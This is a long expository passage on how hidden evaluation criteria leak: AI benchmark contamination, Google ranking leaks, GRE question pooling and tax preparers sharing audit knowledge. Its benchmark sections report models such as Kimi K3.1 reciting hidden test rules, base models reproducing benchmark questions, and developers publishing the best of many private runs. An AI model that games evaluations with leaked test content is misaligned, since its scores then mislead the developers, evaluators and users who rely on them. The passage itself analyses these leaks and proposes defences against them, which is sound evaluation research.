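| 1 | 30 | 11% | 2% |
| 8 | 11 | 50% | 17% |
| 32 | 5 | 80% | 44% |

Developers and customers comparing similar models would probably find an 11-point error unacceptable. Faster corrections let an evaluator reveal more tasks for the same amount of misalignment.

Truong and colleagues propose a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal:

k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ), provided that ρ|F| is greater than σ².

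In their simulations, the formula recommended about 12 tasks per round when ρ was 0.1, but 34 tasks gave the lowest total cost. When ρ was 0.01, it recommended about 10, but 3 was best. The error made little difference in the first case because many choices did almost equally well, but the formula is too rough to use without checking.

The simulations used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Truong and colleagues reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and created a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which covered only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among the eight skills. When the developer was well informed and had enough data, random testing led to a model close to the best possible one for society. A published test did worse, no matter how many of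 the known tasks it included.

Over 200 rounds, misalignment rose steadily without corrections, but rose and then fell with them. The amounts were tiny in the results that Truong and colleagues plot round by round, never exceeding about 0.006 on a scale where the simulated models' value to society ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. Their totals for a wider range of settings imply an average of about 0.04 per round in the worst cases.

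The simulations therefore support the predicted pattern but do not show that leakage does much damage. This may be because the tasks require some of the same skills, so a developer who trains for the wrong algebra task will still improve at the right one.

The results also depend on what the developer believes, which an outsider can't easily measure. A developer who guesses from the start that the evaluator tests only in English can neglect other languages without waiting for fifty rounds of evidence. But a real developer may take months to train a new model, which would slow the gaming.

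Corrections may also be slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. They think many benchmarks are in the worst position in their model because the owners publish every task and rarely make updates.

### Search rankings

Google doesn't disclose how it ranks web pages, and site owners have spent years trying to work it out. An owner can rewrite a page's title, wait, and see whether the page moves up. This feedback is poor compared with the hotel's scores, because Google shows a page's position but not its score, and the position also changes when competitors improve their pages or Google adjusts its system. Even so, the search engine optimisation industry sells advice on how to rank higher.

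In 2024 Google accidentally published internal documentation containing some of what this industry wanted to know. According to Tech Newsday's *Google’s search secrets are accidentally leaked*, it appeared on the code-sharing website GitHub around 13 March. Google tried to correct the mistake on 7 May, but copies had already spread. The files covered more than 2,500 modules and 14,000 attributes, pieces of information Google may use in ranking.

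The leaked Google files named the attributes but not their weights, which ProMarket compares to having a list of ingredients without the recipe. Telangana Today's *Google confirms authenticity of 2,500 leaked search documents* (2024) reports that Google confirmed the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports that Google refused to discuss the details because even confirming or denying them could help spammers.

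The leaked list of attributes is still useful, because Lowd and Meek's method assumes that the attacker already knows which features the classifier uses, and the leak gave site owners thousands of candidates. But even if only 1 per cent of the attributes affected rankings, and Google used a simple weighted sum of them, a site owner who knew which 140 they were would still need 141 exact scores to find the weights. Google doesn't publish any.

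The leak also gave outsiders a way to check Google's statements about its rankings, which are hard to verify when the criteria are secret. Rand Fishkin wrote in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) that many of the source's claims contradicted Google's public statements, including its repeated denials that it used clicks in ranking.

After losing a US antitrust case over search, Google is appealing and has objected to a requirement to disclose some of its search data, partly because of concerns about spam (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026). In a summary of the court documents, Marie Haynes notes that Google attaches spam signals to the pages in its index, and that spam would become difficult to stop if spammers obtained these signals.

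Google's concern is reasonable, even though it has a motive to exaggerate the danger because the disclosures would also help its competitors. A spammer who could see a page's spam score would no longer have to guess whether a disguise had worked.

A competitor might not need to know Google's ranking signals. According to a court document published by the U.S. Department of Justice, someone could closely approximate Google's rankings by training a model to imitate its results. The document's example is RankEmbed, a ranking model that Google trained on a sample from a single month of search data. RankEmbed works well for common searches but can do badly on unusual ones. A site owner with a good imitation could privately test thousands of versions of a page before publishing one, although the imitation would become less accurate each time Google changed its rankings.

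## Private and refreshed test sets for AI models

Developers don't have to infer a benchmark's contents from its scores if they can simply download them. Many benchmark owners publish both the questions and the answers, and hide the answers only from the model while it works. AI benchmarks use four main designs:

- Private: the owner publishes none of the questions.
- Split: the owner publishes some questions for practice and keeps others private.
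- Hidden from the model only: the model can't see the tests that will check its work, but its developer can, because the owner has published them.
- Refreshed: the owner regularly replaces the questions, so that old ones stop counting.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, created a private test called GSM1k to check whether models might have memorised GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that had been online for years. Scale paid people to write roughly 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that some models' accuracy was up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models lost little or nothing.

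Scale also runs leaderboards for other skills, but not all of them are private, since Scale Labs uses both private and open datasets. A more recent private test is *M-GATE*, in which Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measure models' command of 30 languages. They publish the rankings and a few sample questions, but not the questions used for scoring.

The original version of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, had public puzzles and two hidden sets of 100 each. The organisers used the "semi-private" set to test commercial models over the internet, and the private set only for programs that competitors submitted to run offline. A second version, with new puzzles, followed in 2025. SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from Scale, has a public part, a held-out part and a part based on companies' private code.

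Holding questions back doesn't help much if their source is public. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) keep 500 questions on Thai law for testing and publish a similar set for practice. They took the questions and answers from past court decisions, so a model that wasn't trained on a question may still have been trained on the decision it came from.

DeepSWE is a set of 113 new programming tasks that the company Datacurve has published openly. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the software projects they involve. Models therefore couldn't have learned the solutions from those projects' histories. But anyone can download and run Datacurve's *DeepSWE* dataset, so developers could train later models on it.

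### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests that will check it. But the original fixes are online, and many developers train their models on code from these projects.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason the company has since stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized content. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude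 Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

The other reason was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

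These flaws increased the advantage a model gained from contamination. According to *Relic* (2026), test designers can legitimately hide test cases but not requirements. If the instructions ask for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the tests can use files the model has never seen, but they shouldn't require the program to read YAML. A model can meet a hidden requirement only through luck or inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled an option that the tests required but the description left out.

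About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, were flawed. A model without inside knowledge would probably have struggled to score much above 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. The errors mattered less when models were still failing hundreds of sound tasks, but by early 2026 they accounted for much of the remaining failures.

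OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But public tests can end up in later training data, so this advantage may not last. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

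### What models had memorised by November 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

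Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for signs that K3.1 already had information about how Terminal-Bench would grade it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises their report, dated 3 November. In 23.3 per cent of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

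Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and got a lower figure. K3.1 stated a possible hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 in 1. They also asked the models to list their instructions, and wrote the opening of the models' reasoning to encourage an answer. K3.1 then listed possible hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 for 6. Another AI model did the counting, so some of these cases may be mistakes.

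In one task, K3.1 had to harmonise a tune for four voices in the style of Bach. When asked for its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention any. This example alone is weak evidence, because many musicians could guess the usual ranges for a choir. A task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain. K3.1 considered a correction that seemed physically justified, but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out. The instructions contained no such rule, and the hidden test accepts the answer K3.1 submitted.

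K3.1 has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably learned the rules during that training. The experiments can't show whether Moonshot trained on the tests deliberately or collected them by accident with other practice tasks.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo's *MaxxBench*, published on 20 October, makes small changes to DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lower-case file names, and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues compared 89 of the changed tasks with the originals. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8 per cent on the originals and 62.5 per cent on the changed tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 per cent.

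One would expect drops of 13 and 16 points if the models had learned the original tasks too closely, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Separating the two explanations would require testing both versions on a model that had seen neither.

The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for some base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. Qin and colleagues gave four of these models a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, together with the official solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 85 per cent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80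 per cent of GSM8K.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment, but the adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved a memorised question even if it hadn't memorised it. ERNIE didn't reproduce 73 of OpenBookQA's 500 questions, and the adjusted score implies that it answered 71 of those correctly. On the GSM8K problems it didn't reproduce, it got about 86 per cent right, compared with 91 per cent overall. Either ERNIE is good at these tests without memorising them, or it had also trained on many questions that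 it couldn't recite. Testing it on new questions like those in GSM1k would be a better way to find out which is true.

None of these findings involves a fully private test. HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K are public. Terminal-Bench's rules are hidden from the model during an attempt, but the dataset and the grading software are online, as are the original DeepSWE tasks. The findings are good evidence that published tests get into training data, even when they are hidden from the model during an attempt, but they don't show that private tests leak.

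### How private questions get out

Using private questions is the most obvious way to expose them. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send it the questions over the internet, and the developer's servers can store them. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this makes secrecy harder to maintain than in a school exam, because a server can keep an exact copy of every question while a student remembers only a few.

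Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. This is a precaution rather than a finding that developers train on such questions. Taken literally, the suggestion means a private test can give each commercial developer only one fully trustworthy round of scores.

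Scale AI applies a milder version of the rule by excluding models that may have seen its questions in earlier tests, according to Truong and colleagues. ARC-AGI's organisers avoided the problem for their private set by having competitors send in their programs. Evaluators can also avoid it with open-weight models by running them on their own computers. But most leading developers won't hand over their best models, so the strongest models tend to be the hardest to test privately.

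Repeated scoring also leaks information about a private test set. The *ARC Prize 2024* technical report estimated that four competitions had returned about 10,000 scores from the same 100 private puzzles. Random guesses would have revealed little, because each answer is a whole grid of coloured squares, but gradual overfitting was still a risk with such a small set.

People with legitimate access to a private test set can also be a problem. In 2024, Epoch AI began publishing results on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this.

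Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back to check the results. It also admitted it should have been more open about the arrangement. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April solved about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch tested it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was different and the earlier one had probably used far more computing power. But OpenAI could have used the problems to choose between versions of o3 without training on them, and outsiders had no way to check.

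Organisers also give information away by accident. In a paper written at Kaggle, Sculley and colleagues describe several cases from its competitions. In a contest to predict earthquakes, a few teams found and used a research paper that had already described the test data. In another, to detect signals from alien civilisations, the organisers had processed the recordings in order of their correct answers, so competitors could read the answers off the files' timestamps. Both sets of answers were officially secret and had been prepared by careful organisers.

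### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Users keep writing new questions, which makes it hard for models to memorise them. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

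Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if nobody learns anything about the questions. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score 8 points up or down. The highest score will be about 16 points too high on average, while a smaller company that tests only one version won't have its score inflated this way.

The site could remove this bonus by ignoring the votes from private testing and collecting new ones once a model is public. But companies would keep what they had learned about voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 per cent. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model may have become better at pleasing these voters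 without becoming more useful to other people.

Truong and colleagues add that the site's formula for turning votes into rankings is public and fixed, which gives developers a stable target.

### When public and hidden rankings disagree

If developers have fitted their models to public questions, a hidden set should produce a different ranking. This happened in a 2025 competition for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Teams improved their agents against 11 public tasks, and the organisers then scored the agents on 11 hidden ones (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*).

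In the part of the competition that tested how well agents carried out a plan, the public and hidden rankings showed no detectable correlation across 13 teams (−0.13). The public leader fell from 72.7 per cent on the public test to 45.5 on the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

The small number of tasks could explain much of this. An agent with an even chance of completing each task will typically score about 15 points above or below 50% on a set of 11. Its scores on two such sets will typically differ by about 21 points, so the leader's fall of 27 points isn't very surprising. The hidden tasks also involved new types of equipment, so they measured whether agents could cope with unfamiliar machines as well as whether teams had fitted their agents to the public tasks.

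The planning part is better evidence of overfitting. Scores there fell by an average of 11.3 points from the public tasks to the hidden ones, although the rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.69. The organisers had taken each team's best public submission, so some of the fall was probably due to luck in the public scores.

The hidden set also had little influence on who won. The scoring formula gave the public score twice as much weight as the hidden one, and the team that led the public execution ranking finished first overall. Evaluators who want to discourage teams from tuning agents to public tasks should give most of the weight to the hidden score, as Kaggle usually does.

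### Replacing the questions

LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues launched in 2024, deals with leaks by replacing questions. It draws many of them from recent material, such as research papers and news articles. The plan was to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test would be new after six months.

Suppose a benchmark replaces its questions at a steady rate, so that the whole set changes every six months, and publishes each question as soon as it comes into use. A model whose training data end two months before the test could have seen up to two-thirds of the questions. With a four-month gap it could have seen up to a third, and with a six-month gap none. If replacing the whole set took a year, even a model with a six-month gap could have seen many of the questions. The owner can reduce this exposure by keeping the newest questions private until they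 are retired.

Refreshing a benchmark is expensive because experts have to write and check new questions. It also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 60 in March and its successor scores 65 on new questions in September, the new model may be better or the new questions may be easier. The benchmark's owner has to retest the old model on the new questions to find out, but the developer may have withdrawn that model by then.

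Changing existing tasks, as Lo and Lo did, takes less work than writing new ones. Truong and colleagues also describe tests that generate questions from templates, so that no two models see the same ones. Both methods make memorised answers less useful, but a developer can still train a model on questions from the same template. If every question asks how long two trains take to meet, changing the speeds and distances won't test whether the model can do other arithmetic.

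Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions are a better source of new tasks. Each competition has a new problem and a deadline, and all the teams work on it at the same time, so nobody can benefit from results leaked in an earlier round. Kaggle would gain from wider use of competitions, but the argument is reasonable. However, researchers can't rerun a past contest on a newer model and be sure that the model wasn't trained on the answers.

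### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. OpenAI found flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and tests, which were public. Three experts had reviewed every task, but dozens of bad ones still got through. A private benchmark with the same flaws could reject correct answers for years, and developers would have trouble proving it.

Favouritism is even harder to rule out. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI both ranks models and sells training data to the companies that build them. Even without intending to help anyone, its staff could write training examples that resemble the test. A client's model would then score higher, and nobody outside the company could see why.

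Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This would help outsiders judge whether a test makes sense, but not whether the answers to individual questions are correct. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds, which would make an unfair one harder to notice.

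A benchmark owner can also let a neutral organisation hold the questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software on images that it keeps from the participating companies. It publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST doesn't sell a competing product, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but outsiders still have to trust its staff. Staff can leak secrets, as when KPMG obtained its inspection list from people at a regulator.

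Publishing the questions once they are no longer in use lets others check the test for mistakes. Patel and colleagues found one in their competition's records. One part of the score was supposed to count for 10 per cent, but the organisers had measured it from 0 to 1 and everything else from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues have released the tasks and scoring records so that others can look for more mistakes.

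Publishing a test later works best if the owner can't quietly change it first. Before testing any model, the owner can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. When the questions come out, anyone can recalculate the code and compare it. But by then, people have already used the scores to choose a model or decide whether it is safe to release.

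Secure computation could provide some assurance earlier. The developer would encrypt the model and the evaluator would encrypt the questions. A sealed part of a computer's processor would then decrypt both, run the test and release only the score. The developer wouldn't see the questions, and the evaluator wouldn't get a copy of the model. This might persuade companies to allow tests of models they would never hand over. But it would prove only that a particular model got a certain score on a specific set of questions. Someone independent would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were good.

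## Intermediaries that pool what measured parties learn

A secret can survive everyone who learns a small part of it and still be lost once someone collects the parts. Suppose an exam draws 30 questions at random from a pool of 1,000. A candidate who remembers all 30 knows 3 per cent of the pool, which is little help to a friend who sits the exam the following week. A coaching school that questions candidates as they leave can do much better. If the pool has N questions, each candidate sees k of them and m candidates report back, the school can expect to know a share of

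1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

Each candidate has a 97 per cent chance of not seeing a given question, and the school lacks that question only if none of the m candidates saw it.

| Candidates who report back | Share known, pool of 1,000 | Share known, pool of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 50 | 78% | 53% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95% |

Doubling the pool only doubles the number of candidates the school needs. Poor memories raise that number in the same way. If each candidate remembers only 10 questions (k = 10), the school needs about 300 people to learn 95 per cent of the smaller pool, and it can do so without an insider like the ones who gave KPMG its inspection list.

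### Rebuilding a graduate entrance exam

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for American graduate schools. Its owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced a computer version in November 1993. The paper version had new questions each time, but ETS offered it only four times a year. The computer version ran almost every day and reused questions from a pool, choosing each one based on the candidate's previous answers. The Princeton Review, a coaching company, warned that a large group of candidates would together have seen much of the pool, according to The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993).

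A rival company, Kaplan, tried this in 1994. It sent 20 employees to take the GRE once each and remember what they could. Within a few weeks they had collected 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan's GRE director said the company wanted to find out what a few people could put together by talking to their friends. Its employees may have been better at this than an ordinary group of friends, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* describes 22 "expert test takers" in nine cities.

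By the pooling formula, 20 people must each bring back about 7 per cent of a pool to learn 75 per cent of it together. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, reports in *ETS and Test Cheating* that Kaplan showed ETS parts of 200 questions. If those questions were the 70 to 80 per cent of the pool, it held fewer than 300 questions, for a test that roughly 100,000 people a year were taking on computer.

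Court documents quoted by FairTest show that a year before the launch, two ETS test developers had worried about groups memorising parts of the pool and combining them. ETS nevertheless used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. Its president, Nancy Cole, later conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

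ETS stopped the computer test for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller proportion of students. It planned more question pools and hundreds of extra questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). ETS also sued Kaplan, which agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again, according to Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998).

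Cole pointed out that Kaplan had a commercial motive, because coaching companies could fill large classes before a few fixed test dates more cheaply than they could teach all year. She also said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised. But candidates were soon pooling questions for their own benefit. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes how they posted memorised questions on Chinese- and Korean-language websites after taking the test.

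ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. Government Technology reported that the sharp rise was only in verbal scores. Better English teaching could also raise verbal scores, but it is unlikely to have improved suddenly in just the places where many candidates could read those websites. ETS wouldn't say when the answers appeared or when it noticed the rise, so outsiders couldn't check whether the answers were online before scores rose.

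ETS suspended the computer version in all four places and went back to paper there. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that ETS then spent four years and $12 million on a revised GRE in response to the security problems, but abandoned it because it couldn't provide enough seats and test centres. The existing test ran more than 250 times a year. Holding fewer sessions gives early candidates fewer chances to help later ones, but the exam owner has to seat far more people at once.

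### Exposure limits and rotating pools

The pooling formula assumes that every question is equally likely to appear, but an adaptive test may repeatedly select the questions that reveal most about a candidate's ability. In *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Chang and Zhang (2002) calculated how many questions any group of candidates should have in common if all questions were equally likely, as a benchmark for real tests.

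Suppose a computer draws each 30-question test from a pool of 1,000 questions, taking half the test from the same 100 questions and half from the other 900. Ten candidates will together learn only 22 per cent of the pool, compared with 26 per cent if the computer chose evenly. But they will know 48 per cent of the next candidate's test, because half of it comes from the same 100 questions. *The Relationship Between Item Exposure and Test Overlap in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2003) shows that the average overlap between two tests depends on both the mean and the variance of the questions' exposure rates. In this example the mean is 3 per cent either way, but the uneven choice raises the average overlap from 3 to 8 per cent.

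One common remedy is to limit how many candidates see each question. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes the Sympson-Hetter method, which might allow no more than 20 per cent of candidates to see any one question. A candidate's friend is then unlikely to have seen a particular question, but if ten candidates pool their memories, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them has. A 30-question test could also meet this limit with a bank of only 150 questions.

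Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared three ways of choosing questions. Picking the most informative question available under a Sympson-Hetter limit was the most vulnerable to theft. They found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially soon after a question pool came into use, when thieves have longer to profit from what they learn.

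Exam owners can also divide their questions into several pools. *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* (Wang et al., 2022) notes that many adaptive tests rotate them. The benefit comes from taking a pool out of use. Using four pools of 250 at once, with candidates assigned at random, does not change what a coaching school learns on average, because each candidate still has a 3 per cent chance of seeing any given question. If 25 candidates report back in the first week and the owner keeps using the same pool of 1,000, the school will know about 53 per cent of every later test. If the owner switches to a new pool of 250 each week, the school will know 96 per cent of the first pool and nothing about the next three. The school can still help candidates who test later in the first week, or whenever the first pool returns.

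The design of the pools therefore matters. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) identifies when several pools are safer than one and proposes an adjusted design that is safer than either. The pools also need to be equally difficult, or a candidate's result will depend partly on the test date. *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing* (Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden) describes a way to divide a large pool into smaller ones meant to be equally difficult, which was tried on questions from the American law school admission test.

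Stricter protection against large groups may require longer tests, according to *General Test Overlap Control*. Owners can also look for questions that have suddenly become easier, but this helps only if they have replacements ready. *Upon Repeated Reflection* quotes the testing researchers Davey and Nering, who call the fight for pool security "ultimately a losing battle". Their pessimism seems justified for any pool that stays in use indefinitely. An owner who can write questions faster than candidates reveal them is in a better position.

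### What tax preparers pass on

Accountants pool what their clients learn about tax audits, and this sometimes makes people more honest. Suppose a tax authority audits a random 3 per cent of returns every year. A single taxpayer will be audited about once in 33 years and may have only a vague idea of the odds. An accountant with 300 clients sees about nine audits a year, enough to estimate the rate better, though not to predict whose return will be audited next. Learning the accountant's estimate should make clients more careful if they thought the risk was 1 per cent, and less careful if they thought it was 10 per cent.

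A secret formula is more vulnerable. Suppose the authority audits everyone who claims more than a hidden amount for travel, somewhere between zero and £10,000. A taxpayer who tries a different claim each year, halving the possible range each time, needs about eight years to find the limit to within £50. An accountant with 200 clients whose claims are spread evenly over the range can find it as precisely in one year by noting which clients were audited.

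The best evidence that tax preparers spread fear of enforcement comes from Italy. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*, studied about 4.7 million sole proprietors between 2007 and 2013, of whom 97 per cent used an accountant. People reported 7.5 per cent more income the year after they were audited, and 1.5 per cent more the year after the tax agency audited another client of their accountant. Audits of similar people with different accountants had no such effect, so local gossip or news within a trade is an unlikely explanation.

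The effect on audited people faded to 18 per cent of its original size after three years, while the effect on the accountant's other clients grew. Accountants had 31 clients on average, so an audit raised the unaudited clients' total reported income by more than three times as much as the audited person's. The agency did not choose people to audit at random, but Battaglini and colleagues treated the audits as random after accounting for the data used to select people. This is reasonable but provides weaker evidence than an experiment would.

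An American experiment found a smaller effect. *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2018) studied 12,172 firms that the IRS suspected of falling behind on payroll taxes. The IRS randomly assigned each firm a visit from an officer, a letter or neither. In the next quarter, 58 per cent of the firms left alone paid something, and a visit raised this share by 13 percentage points. Other firms that used the same individual preparer as a visited firm paid about 2 per cent more tax, although the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). Letters had no detectable effect on the preparers' other clients.

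Boning and colleagues estimate that each visit brought in $107,878 directly and another $14,437 (standard error $8,169) from firms that shared a preparer with the visited firm. Both amounts are rough because their measure gives a lot of weight to firms that go from paying nothing to paying something. Sharing a postcode with a visited firm made no difference.

Firms also pass on warnings directly. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) found that letters about mismatched sales records led sellers in Uganda to correct their reports even when the letters went only to buyers.

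Accountants can spread ways to evade tax as well. Battaglini and colleagues found that people tended to evade more if their accountant's other clients did. Some of this was due to sorting, since clients whose accountant retired or closed the business tended to move to another whose clients had a similar record of evasion. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that accountants both help willing clients to evade and warn them about audits. But the researchers measured evasion by what auditors found, so clients whose accountant taught them a trick that auditors couldn't detect would look honest in the data.

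### Who gets the pooled knowledge

People can also pool information themselves, without an accountant or a coaching school. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), Bechavod and colleagues model people who work out a hidden scoring rule from their peers' results, as the loan applicants did from their contacts. An applicant whose friends have never had a mortgage can't learn from them how the bank treats mortgages. Two equally creditworthy applicants with different friends may therefore get different decisions. The bank may be unable to correct for this, because regulators often require it to use the same rule for everyone.

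Being able to act on a tip can be a disadvantage if the tip is wrong. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, compare groups that find it more or less costly to change what the evaluator measures. In a simple version of this problem, each point of improvement earns w, and x points cost x²/(2a), where a is larger for people who find change easy. Someone who overestimates or underestimates w by e ends up with a net gain of

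a(w² − e²) / 2.

If w is 10 and the guess is wrong by 5, a person with a = 1 gains 37.5 and a person with a = 2 gains 75. If the guess is wrong by 20, the first loses 150 and the second loses 300, because the second finds change easier and so does more of the wrong thing. Avasarala and colleagues show that the gap between groups can grow without limit if people take noisy information at face value, but stays bounded if they weigh it against what they already believed.

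Accurate information, by contrast, helps only those who get it. GRE candidates couldn't use the websites if they didn't read Chinese or Korean, or had never heard of them. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* cites studies showing that test-takers differ in whether they know that examiners reuse leaked questions and whether they are willing to memorise them. If coaching schools charge for what they collect, income also affects who benefits. Where candidates compete for a limited number of places, raising some scores this way pushes honest candidates down the list.

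An exam owner can remove this advantage by publishing old questions. FairTest says that New York extended some of its disclosure rules to computer-adaptive exams partly for this reason. The owner then has to replace the published questions, but it would have had to replace any that leaked anyway. Search engines face a similar choice, since site owners already buy advice based on many other people's rankings.

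### Shared work in AI contests

Contestants in AI competitions pool both useful methods and ways to raise a score. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a contest in which 4,355 teams trained small add-ons (adapters) to help the same language model solve puzzles. Some competitors discussed a default answer that raised the public score but lowered the private one. Anyone who followed the discussion could adopt this trick without using a submission to discover it.

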